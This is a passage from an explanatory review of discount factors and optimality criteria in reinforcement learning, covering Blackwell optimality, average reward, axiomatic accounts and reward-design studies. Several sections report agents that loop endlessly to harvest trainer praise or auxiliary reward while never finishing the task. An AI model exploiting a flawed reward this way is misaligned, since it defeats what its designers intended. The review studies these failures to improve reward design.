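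### Shorter reasoning at the same accuracy

Training a language model to reason briefly is a practical use of the second tie-break. Ayoub and colleagues, whose theorem says that Blackwell-optimal policies are the shortest among the most accurate, prove it with a version of the same expansion. Let p be the probability that a policy answers correctly, and let L be the average number of steps it takes when it does. Its discounted value is then

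p × (1 − (1−γ)(L−1)) + a remainder.

For γ close enough to 1, a more accurate policy is better, whatever its length. Between equally accurate policies, the second part makes the shorter one better. In Veinott's ladder, every policy has gain 0, accuracy is the bias, and length affects h₁.

If no answer takes more than H steps, the remainder is at most (H−1)(H−2)/2 × (1−γ)². For H = 1,000 tokens, this bound is about 0.005 at γ = 0.9999 but about 0.5 at γ = 0.999. The simple formula is therefore reliable only when 1/(1−γ) is well above H.

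A small example in the paper shows how too low a discount factor γ can favour a faster but less reliable policy. Suppose two policies always succeed, taking 3.1 and 3.5 steps on average, and a third takes 2 steps but succeeds 90% of the time. The 3.1-step policy beats the 3.5-step one at every γ between 0 and 1, but it beats the 2-step one only when γ is above about 0.908. This threshold rises towards 1 as the 2-step policy becomes more reliable, reaching about 0.991 when it succeeds 99% of the time.

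Each question a model answers is a separate MDP with its own threshold. Ayoub and colleagues note that for any finite collection of questions, a discount factor above the largest threshold works for all of them. The question with the largest threshold therefore determines how high the discount factor must be, and nobody can compute that threshold for a real model.

The theorem that a threshold exists also needs a finite set of policies, but training adjusts probabilities continuously. The paper therefore considers the model as people would deploy it, always choosing the most likely next token. A finite vocabulary and a limit on length allow only finitely many such policies.

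For the experiments, they trained models with group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and scores them against one another. The discount depended only on the number of reasoning tokens, so it did not reward the model for shortening the final answer or skipping the required format. A separate penalty kept the model close to a reference version of itself, which they updated during training.

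Because discounting shortens the answers, the discounted runs also sampled more of them, so that every method processed a similar number of tokens. This makes the training compute comparable, but it also means that the discounted models learned from more attempts, which may account for some of the accuracy they kept.

On the grade-school problems, discounting shortened answers by an average of 48 tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. At γ = 0.9999 per token, that reduction would offset a loss of about 0.4 percentage points of accuracy in the discounted objective. The measured loss was far smaller, so the undiscounted model was evidently producing tokens that didn't help it. The trained model isn't necessarily Blackwell optimal, since a policy with even shorter answers and the same accuracy might exist.

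Discounting also does not discourage long wrong answers, because a wrong answer receives a reward of 0 whatever its length. L is therefore the average length of correct answers only, and a Blackwell-optimal model could reason up to the token limit on every question it was going to get wrong. Ayoub and colleagues describe a small penalty per token as equivalent to discounting in this setting, but an ordinary per-token penalty would shorten wrong answers too.

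## Which criterion fits what people mean by optimal

In a finite MDP, a Blackwell-optimal policy passes three of the four tests for intuitively optimal behaviour. It finishes worthwhile work, doesn't waste time and doesn't give up a large lasting good for a small early one. It fails the fourth test because it accepts any one-off loss in exchange for a lasting gain, however small the gain.

| Test | Discounting at a fixed γ | Average reward | Blackwell optimality |
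|---|---|---|---|
| Finish worthwhile work | Fails if the benefit lies too far beyond the effective horizon | Passes only if unfinished work lowers the average | Passes |
| Do not waste time | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Do not trade a large lasting good for a small early one | Fails if γ is too low | Passes | Passes |
| Do not accept an enormous loss for a negligible lasting gain | Passes unless γ is extremely close to 1 | Fails | Fails |

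Discounting, unlike Blackwell optimality, lets a designer change which behaviour is optimal by adjusting γ, but a γ that is high enough for one choice may be too high for another.

### A million now for a thousandth per step

Suppose an agent can either leave things as they are, earning 0 at every step, or lose 1,000,000 now and gain 0.001 at every step afterwards. Accepting the loss is Blackwell optimal because it is the better choice for every discount factor above about 0.999999999. The agent would need a billion steps to recover the loss, which is about 32 years if a step is a second and 2.7 million years if a step is a day.

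If the process never ends, there is a case for accepting, because the agent's lead eventually exceeds any finite number. But people usually model a process as endless because nobody knows when it will end. If there is a one-in-a-million chance of stopping after each step, the agent gives up 1,000,000 for a lasting gain that adds up to about 1,000 on average.

The trade also conflicts with a standard axiom of decision theory called continuity. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, continuity requires some probability at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be a gain of 0.001 per step forever, B nothing, and C a single loss of 1. Under Blackwell optimality, any gamble with a positive chance of A is better than B, because its average reward is positive. With no chance of A, the gamble is C, which is worse than B. No probability makes the gamble exactly as good as B,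 so assigning a single number to each outcome can't represent these preferences over gambles.

One can still plan with preferences of this kind. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) proves that, for processes of finite length, an optimal policy can exist even when the preferences violate such a condition and no expected reward can express them.

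### Can one treat all times equally and refuse the trade?

It is tempting to look for a criterion that counts every step equally, as Blackwell optimality nearly does, but refuses to lose the million. Jonsson studies axioms that make this impossible. Four of them are enough here:

- A stream that pays more at some step and less at none is better.
- Swapping the rewards of two steps makes no difference.
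- Adding the same stream to both options doesn't change their order.
- If one stream is better than another whenever both stop after n steps, for every large enough n, then it is at least as good when neither stops.

Swapping and adding together allow one to move any reward to the first step. A stream that stops is therefore exactly as good as its total paid at once. If the process stops after two billion steps, or any larger number, losing the million and collecting the gains has a positive total, so it is better than doing nothing. By the last axiom it is at least as good when the process never stops. (It is in fact strictly better, because the same argument works with a gain of 0.0005 per step, and 0.001 is better than that.)

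Someone who refuses the trade has to give up one of these axioms. Discounting violates the axiom about swapping rewards, and planning for a finite lifetime violates the axiom that a lead counts however late it comes. Average reward violates the first axiom because it ignores an extra reward at a single step, but someone who uses it still accepts the trade.

Jonsson adds one more axiom, that putting the same reward in front of two streams doesn't change their order. He proves that, at least among policies that depend only on the current state, any policy that is optimal under a ranking satisfying all five axioms has the best gain, and the best bias among policies with that gain. The axioms don't require the finer tie-breaks of Blackwell optimality. *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (2018), by Jonsson and Voorneveld, proposes a principle that conflicts with those tie-breaks, that postponing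 a stream by one step does no harm if the reward in the added step equals the stream's long-run average. Under this principle, the two streams in Jonsson's shuttling example are equally good at c = 1, whereas the first is better under Blackwell optimality.

### The case for average reward

In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) object to discounting on different grounds. They consider tasks that never end, such as routing internet packets or controlling the temperature of a data centre, and agents that can't represent every policy, such as a neural network with a limited number of parameters.

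A discounted-optimal policy must be best from every state. Such a policy exists when the agent can choose an action separately for each state, but it may not exist otherwise. Suppose a system alternates between states X and Y whatever the agent does, and the agent can't tell them apart, so it must behave the same way in both. Action a earns 3 in X and 0 in Y, and action b earns 0 in X and 2 in Y. At γ = 0.5 the values are as follows.

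| Policy | Value from X | Value from Y | Average of the two | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Always b | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2 | 1 |

Always choosing a is best from X, and always choosing b is best from Y. No available policy is best from both, even one that chooses at random. Somebody has to decide how much each starting state counts to pick a policy.

Naik and colleagues reject comparing policies by their discounted value in the starting state alone, because this gives too much importance to the beginning of a very long life, and the agent may never return to that state. They prefer to weight each state's value by the share of time the policy spends there in the long run, and the discount factor then has no effect on how policies rank.

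To see why, let d(s) be the policy's long-run share of time in state s, r(s) its expected reward there and V(s) its discounted value from there. The value of a state is the reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Averaging this over the states gives

sum of d(s)V(s) = sum of d(s)r(s) + γ × (average value of the next state).

The first term on the right is the gain, g. If the current state follows the long-run shares, so does the next one, because those shares stay the same from step to step. The average value of the next state is therefore the same as the average on the left. Calling it A gives

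A = g + γA, so A = g/(1−γ).

The values in the table match this, since 1.5/0.5 is 3 and 1/0.5 is 2. The factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, so ranking policies by A gives the same order as ranking them by gain, whatever γ is. Naik and colleagues point out that this also holds for other discount weights if their sum is finite and they don't depend on the state.

An ordinary discounted algorithm can fail to maximise average reward if γ is too low. Naik and colleagues give an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between an immediate reward of 1 and a reward of 2 that arrives on the fifth step. If both loops take five steps, the average rewards per step are 0.2 and 0.4, so the larger reward has twice the averaged discounted value at every γ. But Q-learning, for example, compares discounted values in the state where the agent chooses. There, the larger reward is better only if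 2γ⁴ exceeds 1, or γ is above about 0.84.

Naik and colleagues are right that the early part of an endless task shouldn't alone determine which policy is optimal. But weighting states by the long-run share of time spent in them gives the early part no weight at all, so a policy can waste any finite amount of time at the start without lowering its average reward.

Some tasks also have natural weights for the starting states. Ayoub and colleagues score a language model by its average value over a distribution of questions. This gives each policy a single number, which lets them prove that any finite set of policies contains a Blackwell-optimal one. Without such weights, a finite set may not contain one. If action a earned 2 in X instead of 3, then at every γ below 1, always choosing a would be better from X and always choosing b would be better from Y, so neither policy would be Blackwell optimal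 from both states. Their gains would be equal, so both would be optimal under average reward. With a 60% chance of starting in X, always choosing a would have the higher average value at every γ below 1.

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) repeats this objection and adds that discounted solutions in continuing tasks are sensitive to where the agent starts.

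### How researchers grade their agents

The measures researchers use are some evidence of what they want. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) observes that most leading algorithms maximise a discounted sum, but researchers usually judge them by total or average reward. It calls the discounted objective "a crutch" for long-term average performance. Researchers typically run the trained agent for a fixed number of steps and add up the rewards without a discount, which Dewanto and Gallagher argue is closer to the gain than to the discounted value.

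This practice counts against discounting but doesn't clearly favour average reward, because a total over a fixed number of steps includes early rewards and losses. Over 1,000 steps, an owner who repairs the leaking machine at once scores −100, while one who plans to repair it after a million steps scores −500, although both have the same gain. Over the same 1,000 steps, an agent that gives up 1,000,000 for an extra 0.001 per step finishes about 999,999 behind one that does nothing. The graders seem to want good performance over some long but finite period, a criterion that would pass all four tests if they chose the period well.

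Dewanto and Gallagher recommend different criteria for different problems. If the agent keeps returning to every state, they favour gain, because waste then recurs and lowers the average. They also like that gain has no discount factor to tune and that the optimal gain is the same from every starting state. If the agent leaves some states for good, they recommend the finer criteria in Veinott's ladder, starting with bias.

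This deals with wasted time, apart from the ties and very slow cycles that can remain even in recurrent problems, but not with enormous one-off losses, because every criterion in the hierarchy compares gain first. Dewanto and Gallagher ask whether it is ethical to run a suboptimal policy for ever after choosing the wrong criterion. The same question applies to a policy that is optimal only because its owners are assumed to live for ever.

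### Discounts that vary with the situation

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the preferences instead and asks what form a rational agent's utility must take. The agent compares pairs of a starting state and a policy to follow from there. Four of his seven axioms are the usual ones for choice under risk, including continuity. The other three are about behaviour over time:

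- The agent is indifferent between policies that produce the same behaviour.
- Its ranking of future plans stays the same before and after it takes an action.
- Following a policy for n steps and then switching to another becomes as good as never switching, as n grows.

From these Pitis derives

utility of taking action a in state s = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × expected utility from the next state.

This looks like ordinary discounting, except that the discount Γ can depend on the state and the action. Pitis illustrates why one might need this with an agent that walks along a cliff for ever. There are three parallel paths, and the agent can jump down a level but can't climb up again. The designer assigns these utilities:

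| Route | Utility |
|---|---|
| Low path for ever | 100 |
| High path for ever | 50 |
| Middle path for ever | 0 |
| From the middle, jump to the low path at once | 80 |
| The same, after one more step on the middle path | 70 |
| From the high path, jump down twice at once | 70 |
| The same, after one more step on the high path | 60 |

No fixed γ fits these numbers. One more step on the middle path changes a utility of 80 into 70, so its reward must be 70 − 80γ. By the same reasoning, the reward for a step on the high path must be 60 − 70γ. Staying on a path forever is worth its reward divided by 1 − γ, so the middle path is worth 10 more than the high path at every γ. But the designer values the high path 50 more than the middle one.

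Letting the discount vary resolves the conflict. For example, a step on the high path can have a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, while a step on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875. All seven utilities are then correct.

There are more natural cases than the cliff preferences, which look contrived. One is the machine that breaks down less often in gentle use. It needs a discount of 0.99 for normal use and 0.999 for gentle use if the transition probabilities don't include the breakdown.

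Γ can even exceed 1 if the agent can't stay in that situation forever. In one of Pitis's variations, an agent that tries to stay on the high path slips to the middle path half the time. If the discount for trying is 1.2, the utility U of trying until it slips and then jumping to the low path satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U is 182.5.

Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, some reward function gives the right optimal policy and the right utility for that policy, which partly justifies a fixed γ. However, his formula for that reward function uses the optimal utilities, so the designer must already have solved the problem. The reward function can also misrank suboptimal policies, as in the cliff example, and an agent that learns imperfectly may end up choosing among them.

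The last of Pitis's axioms excludes average reward from the outset, so the axioms don't refute it. Repairing the leaking machine after n steps has gain 0 for every n, while never repairing it has gain −0.5, so the gains don't approach each other as n grows, which violates the axiom. Someone who thinks the distant future should count in full would reject that axiom.

### When preferences determine the discount

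In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) give a similar result that also covers undiscounted goals. Richard Sutton's hypothesis is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling and colleagues ask what conditions preferences must meet for this to be true. They consider preferences over finite histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between them.

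Their first four axioms are again standard. The designer can compare any two gambles, has no cyclical preferences, keeps the same preference when both options are mixed with the same third one, and satisfies continuity. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, specifies how a delay affects the difference between two histories.

Suppose a robot can make a delivery worth 10 or one worth 4, and it may first have to wait for an hour. With a discount of 1, the designer is indifferent between two coin flips:

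- Heads, the robot waits and then makes the large delivery. Tails, it makes the small one at once.
- Heads, the robot waits and then makes the small delivery. Tails, it makes the large one at once.

Both gambles have the same chance of a wait and the same chance of each delivery. The designer doesn't care which delivery comes late. A designer who does care would prefer the second gamble, and one can measure how strongly by making the wait more likely in both until they are equally good. If that happens when heads has a probability of 2/3, the discount for the hour is 1/2. In general, that probability is 1/(1+γ), where γ is the discount.

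If waiting gives a reward of −1 and the discount factor is 1/2, the delayed deliveries are worth −1 + 10/2 = 4 and −1 + 4/2 = 1. The first gamble is then worth 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 4 = 4, and the second is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 10 = 4. The axiom requires that the same odds make the two gambles equally good for every pair of histories that could follow the wait. A designer who discounts large deliveries more steeply than small ones violates it.

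Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a utility u, a reward r and a discount γ between 0 and 1 such that

u(step, then history) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(history),

and the designer always prefers the higher expected utility. The preferences fix the reward up to a choice of units. They also fix the discount, which can differ from one step to another. The paper includes a procedure for finding both by asking the designer to compare histories. It computes a step's discount by dividing by that step's own reward, though, so it needs a different comparison for a step whose reward is 0.

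Under these axioms, the discount is part of the goal. An engineer who changes γ to make training more stable therefore changes the agent's goal, even if the rewards stay the same. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly treats a reward function together with a discount factor as one of several ways to specify an objective, and compares these ways by the policy rankings they can express.

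### From finite histories to endless ones

The theorem covers only finite histories, so Bowling and colleagues need a further rule to compare policies that run for ever. They prefer one policy to another if its expected total reward, after any discounting, is at least as high at every step from some point onwards. The five axioms don't imply this rule. Bowling and colleagues describe it as one simple way to handle infinite sequences and mention others, including Pitis's.

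If the discount is 1 everywhere, the rule is the overtaking criterion. Bowling and colleagues show that it ranks the policy with the higher average reward first or, if the averages are equal, the one with the higher bias, as long as the running total of reward above the average converges. An agent that is optimal under this criterion therefore repairs the leaking machine at once. It also accepts the loss of a million, because its total is ahead at every step after the first billion or so.

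With a discount, the rule nearly always ranks policies in the same order as their discounted values, but it can break a tie. At γ = 0.995, repairing the machine at once and never repairing it both have a value of −100. Repairing brings the running total to −100 immediately, while never repairing approaches −100 from above. Never repairing therefore ranks higher, because its running total is always slightly better.

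The rule can also fail to give an answer, even though the designer can compare any two finite histories. In Jonsson's shuttling example, which policy is ahead can keep changing. Bias would usually settle the question, but the designer's preferences over finite histories don't require using it. Two designers could agree about every finite history and still disagree about which endless policy is better. Under the five axioms, the discount is part of the goal, but how to treat infinity is a separate choice.

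Jonsson reports a result by Lauwers that rules out removing the gap with an explicit, complete ranking of all infinite streams. Nobody can explicitly define a ranking that compares every pair of streams of 0s and 1s, always prefers more reward and treats all times equally. The forum post *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics* welcomes Jonsson's work because it avoids this problem by ranking only the streams that arise in MDPs. In a finite MDP, comparing gain and then bias is enough to rank any two policies that depend only on the current state, from any given starting state.

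### When the designer has no complete preferences

Besides the gap at infinity, real designers may not satisfy the five axioms even for finite histories. Bowling and colleagues note that someone can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. They also show that a goal with a hard constraint, such as maximising one reward while keeping the expected total of another at or above zero, can violate both continuity and the axiom about mixing.

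*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) finds that combining the objectives of people who discount differently takes rewards that depend on more than the current state and action. Suppose one user discounts at 0.9 per step and another at 0.99, and the designer gives them equal weight. A reward at step t then has a weight proportional to 0.9^t + 0.99^t. This weight falls by 5.5% from step 0 to step 1, but by only about 1.1% from step 50 to step 51, because the first user's term is by then much smaller than the second's. The agent therefore has to track how much time has passed, and no single γ describes the two users' combined preferences.

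In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) propose judging agents that never stop learning by their regret rather than against an optimal policy. They argue that an agent can't return to an earlier state to try again, so nobody can measure its expected total reward. Regret compares, at each step, the discounted reward the agent can expect from there with what it could expect under some alternative, such as a fixed policy. The agent is "hindsight rational" if its average regret over its life goes to zero for every alternative considered.

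For the leaking machine, this standard shares weaknesses with both discounting and averaging. An owner who never repairs has zero regret if γ is below the threshold of 0.995 and positive regret if γ is above it. An owner who waits a million steps and then repairs has finite total regret, so the average regret still goes to zero. Bowling and Elelimy designed the standard for much less predictable worlds than this one, and they accept that it gives at best a partial ordering of agents.

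A designer who can't rank infinite futures may still be able to answer narrower questions, such as how many steps the agent may take to recover reward it gives up now for a lasting gain. If the answer is N, the agent should give up at most N times the gain per step, which is also the limit under discounting at γ = N/(N+1). With N = 10,000, the agent would give up as much as 10 units of reward for a gain of 0.001 per step, but not a million.

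But the same γ then applies to everything else. At γ = 0.9999, a disaster 100,000 steps away counts for less than 0.005% of its undiscounted value, and a designer who wants early losses to be recovered within 10,000 steps may not have intended that.

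## What happens when people write or infer rewards under the wrong discount factor

A designer may decide that a task calls for γ = 0.9999 but still train the agent at 0.99 because learning is steadier there. Knox calls the first discount factor problem-side and the second algorithmic. The problem-side γ determines how to score a finished policy, while the algorithmic γ is a setting of the learning program and is usually lower.

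Using a lower γ for learning is harmless as long as someone still judges the result by the task's γ. Problems arise when the designer records only one γ. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) notes that researchers had begun to treat γ as a setting to tune, and *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes the line between using γ to define the task and using it for learning as blurred.

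The algorithm's γ can replace the task's without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a robot does one job per run. It can always do a small job worth 2 at once or make a delivery worth 10 that takes 20 steps. On some days it can instead make an urgent repair worth 15 that takes 2 steps. The task has no discount, but the designer trains at γ = 0.9, which reduces the delivery's value to about 1.2, so on ordinary days the robot does the small job. To correct this, the designer doubles the delivery's reward to 20. The delivery is now worth about 2.4, and the robot behaves as intended every day.

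Later a colleague raises γ to 0.99, which is closer to the real task. The delivery now has a discounted value of 16.4 and the repair 14.7, so the robot skips the repair. The reward of 20 was the delivery's real worth adjusted for γ = 0.9, but nobody had recorded the adjustment.

### Praise for every step

People who give rewards in person often make a more extreme version of this mistake. They grade each action by itself, which would be right for an agent with γ = 0, but the agent adds the grades up over a long horizon. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) describes the resulting problem, and *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) examines it in six experiments.

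In their set-up, a trainer watches an agent and presses one key to reward it (+1) and another to punish it (−1). A program learns to predict these signals, and the agent acts to maximise the predicted reward, discounted by γ. The trainer wants the agent to do the task, but the agent can judge its actions only by the predicted reward.

People who train agents usually give more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone looked back at 46 people who had taught agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car out of a valley. Of these, 45 had given more reward than punishment, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more reward than punishment.

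Now suppose a trainer gives 1 for each step towards a goal, including the last, which ends the episode, and −0.5 for each step away. These look like sensible grades. But an agent next to the goal can step back and then forward again, and each such lap gains it 0.5. Doing this for ever is worth

(γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²),

while finishing is worth 1.

| γ | Circling next to the goal | Finishing |
|---|---|---|
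| 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 24.6 | 1 |

The agent finishes only if γ is below about 0.82. If the trainer gives 10 for reaching the goal, this limit rises to about 0.976. With no discount, the total reward from circling is infinite, so no finite reward for the goal is large enough. Knox and Stone call a loop with a net gain a positive circuit. In their example, a loop that averages 0.5 per step is worth 50 at γ = 0.99, which may well exceed any reward the trainer gives for finishing.

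In their first experiment, Knox and Stone gave the reward predictions learned from 19 of the car's trainers to agents with different discount factors. Each agent trained for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps. The car never got out of the valley in time, the worst possible result, with all 19 sets of predictions at γ = 1 and with 18 of them at γ = 0.99. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents at γ = 1, and each was going round in circles. With all 19 sets, agents collected more predicted reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so the agents at γ = 1 were succeeding at their objective.

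These trainers had originally taught an agent with γ = 0 and might have graded a more far-sighted one differently, so in the second experiment, people trained agents live at γ = 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The agent had to find its way through a grid of 30 cells, which took at least 19 steps. The results cover 42 trainers recruited online, with seven to ten at each discount factor.

Success fell as γ rose. Significantly more agents reached the goal all five times at γ = 0 than at 0.9 or 1, although the difference between 0 and 0.7 could have been chance. Trainers adapted, with all of them giving more reward than punishment at γ = 0 and most giving more punishment than reward at 0.99 and above. This was often not enough, because 35 of the 42 trainers still created at least one positive circuit, including half of those who mainly punished.

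Heavy discounting helps here because it makes the agent interpret the grades roughly as the trainer meant them. Nearly all earlier projects had discounted heavily, with discount factors between 0 and 0.9, but nobody had pointed out the pattern. The one apparent exception used γ = 0.99 with steps of 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only 13% of its value.

A trainer could also remove every positive circuit by giving only punishment. The agent would then try to end the episode as soon as possible, which works if the only way to end it is to reach the goal. But if the grid also contains a pit that ends the episode and is nearer than the goal, the agent will go to the pit instead.

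### When the goal leads back to the start

Knox and Stone then repeated the grid experiment with one change. When the agent reached the goal, it went straight back to the start. Its later rewards counted as consequences of its earlier actions, so reaching the goal no longer cut it off from further praise.

In the example above, suppose the agent starts two steps from the goal. Walking to the goal and starting again now earns 1 on every step, which is worth 100 at γ = 0.99, while circling is still worth 24.6. The agent therefore keeps returning to the goal, and does so at any γ below 1. As with the leaking machine, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best here, whereas in a task that ends it favours policies that take longer. A trainer's habit of praising too much therefore does less damage, though it can still do some if a loop earns more per step than the route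 to the goal.

With 107 trainers in this version, agents did about equally well at every γ below 1, and the rate of complete success was highest at γ = 0.99. They did clearly worse only at γ = 1, and even there the difference from γ = 0.99 narrowly missed statistical significance.

The far-sighted agents had also learned more about where the goal was. Knox and Stone started successfully trained agents from each of ten cells off the best route, and 18 of the 19 trained at γ = 0.99 reached the goal from all ten. When the researchers blocked the route just before the goal, 9 of those 19 found another way. Only two of the agents trained at other discount factors did, one at 0.9 and one at 1. Agents at different discount factors may have visited different cells during training, which may confound the comparison. Still, the result fits the idea that a myopic agent learns which way to turn in each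 cell, while a far-sighted one can learn about the goal those turns lead to.

These agents could recalculate the value of every cell about 40 times per step, which is possible only in a small world. Knox and Stone also tried a planner that mostly updates cells near the agent, as many practical algorithms do. Agents using it took an average of 272 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 93 with the full planner. They suspect praise is again the cause. All values start at 0, so places where the agent has already received praise look better than places it hasn't seen, and the agent stays near the praised ones.

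However, the weaker planner did better than the full one when a pit was added and episodes ended. Knox and Stone attribute this to the weaker planner being worse at finding the positive circuits. An agent with the wrong objective can do less harm if it is bad at pursuing it, but this is not safe to rely on as agents improve. Knox and Stone recommended myopic learning for applications of the time, and far-sighted learning in tasks that restart for research.

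Positive circuits also occur without a human trainer. *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (2023) discusses how agents that trace nerve fibres through brain scans may loop inside the white matter, because reaching the grey matter would end the episode and stop the rewards. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023), a standard learner collected a lot of a designer's auxiliary reward by looping around a central state but never solved the task. The paper's method adjusts γ and the reward together, and it learned to lower γ during training.

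More recent theory describes the same confusion as one between means and ends. A step towards the goal is good because of where it leads, so a trainer who rewards the step has put part of its future value into the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example in which even a slight mixture of means and ends makes the agent's behaviour severely misaligned.

### Rewards tuned to one discount factor

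Experts who write reward functions in code have the same habits. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They train an agent, look at what it does, change the rewards and try again, as the robot's designer did with the delivery.

Booth and colleagues tested how far the results depend on γ in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent has 200 steps and should spend as many as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step. A reward function assigns one number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They tested 5,196 such functions with Q-learning at γ = 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and ranked the functions by how many steps the agents spent not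 hungry.

The rankings were almost uncorrelated. On a scale where 1 means the same order, the correlation was 0.07 between γ = 0.99 and 0.8, 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5. Ignoring ties, a reward function that beats another at one γ also beats it at a different γ only 52% to 56% of the time. For example, one function gives 0.1 when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 2,000 training episodes, agents trained on it averaged between 5,000 and 20,000 steps without hunger at γ = 0.99, but between 87,000 and 102,000 at γ = 0.8.

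Changing the learning rate had a similar effect, with a correlation of 0.11. Changing the algorithm did too. In a test of 107 reward functions, five of the six correlations between algorithms lay between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth was 0.25.

These figures overstate how often a change of γ makes a reward function wrong. The score covers all of training, so a function can drop in the ranking because agents learn from it more slowly, even if the optimal policy is still the intended one. Each score is also an average of only ten runs, and noise lowers correlations. But Booth and colleagues reran the most extreme cases 1,000 times and found that those differences were not due to noise.

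They then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, design rewards for the same task. Each had an hour to choose the four numbers, an algorithm and its settings, including γ.

- With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 submitted rewards whose optimal policy did the task properly.
- With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did. The other 16 (53%) had written down a different task.
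- Of the 22 who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had overfitted by the study's definition.

The last figure is weaker evidence of overfitting than it sounds. Booth and colleagues counted a person as overfitting if an earlier attempt did much better than the final one under at least one of three standard algorithms. They didn't check whether the final attempt did better under the person's own settings, as overfitting would normally imply. Some of the 15 may have picked the wrong attempt rather than overfitted.

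The 53% is stronger evidence because the test used each person's own γ and calculated the optimal policy directly. Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to how people chose the reward values. Of the 30 people, 83% ranked the four conditions by how good it was to be in each, much as the trainers had graded single steps. One person gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. With these rewards, the optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink.

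The individual rewards are reasonable as grades, but the agent maximises their sum. By a rough count, it earns more by staying at the water than by travelling to the food. In the hard layout, the food is nine steps from the water. On a trip that goes well, the agent earns about 2.7 on the way out and 10 while eating, since thirst takes ten steps to arrive on average, and then loses 9 on the way back. This comes to about 0.13 per step, compared with at least 0.18 for staying at the water. On 61% of trips, thirst sets in before the agent reaches the food.

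Booth and colleagues advise designers to write two reward functions, just as they should choose two discount factors. One defines the task and is used to judge results, and the other helps the algorithm learn. The robot's designer could then have kept the reward for delivery at 10 in the first function and experimented freely with the second.

Recent work confirms that γ and the reward need to fit each other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained agents to adjust a search algorithm while it runs. Higher discount factors consistently gave faster searches with two reward functions, especially on larger problems, but slower searches with a third, which shifts the rewards. This is plausibly because the searches end, so a shift changes how much the agent gains by prolonging them, and this effect is larger the higher the discount factor.

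### Scoring a reward and a discount factor together

Since neither the reward nor γ determines the behaviour alone, it makes sense to test them as a pair. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of possible outcomes, which can include gambles. The discounted total of the rewards gives a second verdict on each pair. The score is

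(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs on which the two verdicts agree and Q the number on which they are opposite. X counts the pairs that tie only under the rewards, and Y those that tie only for the person. A score of 1 means full agreement and −1 complete disagreement.

Their example is a car that can arrive safely (worth 10), stay parked (0) or crash (−50). A drive with a 10% chance of crashing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is more than staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The rewards match people's preferences on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

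That calculation has no discount. Suppose the safe drive takes 100 steps and the crash comes at step 50. The risky drive is then worth 9γ^100 − 5γ^50, which is negative for any γ below about 0.988. At γ = 0.98, the same rewards therefore get a perfect score, but only because discounting shrinks the late arrival more than the earlier crash. If the crash came at step 99, the risky drive would again have the higher value. A crash penalty larger than 90 corrects the ranking without any discount. Since a bad pair can get a perfect score on a few comparisons, the comparisons need to vary in timing as well as outcome.

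Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two reward functions for the food-and-water task. The practitioners picked the one that produced better policies 65% of the time without the score, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the rankings. The expert ranking behind the score came from the task's own measure of success, so the test did not include the errors a real expert would make or the effort the ranking would take.

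A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), gave eleven practitioners the harder task of tuning eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Six of them saw the score after each change. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards hit the landing pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. With groups this small, the true difference could be much smaller. Tuning was still laborious, taking 44 adjustments on average with the score and 50 without it.

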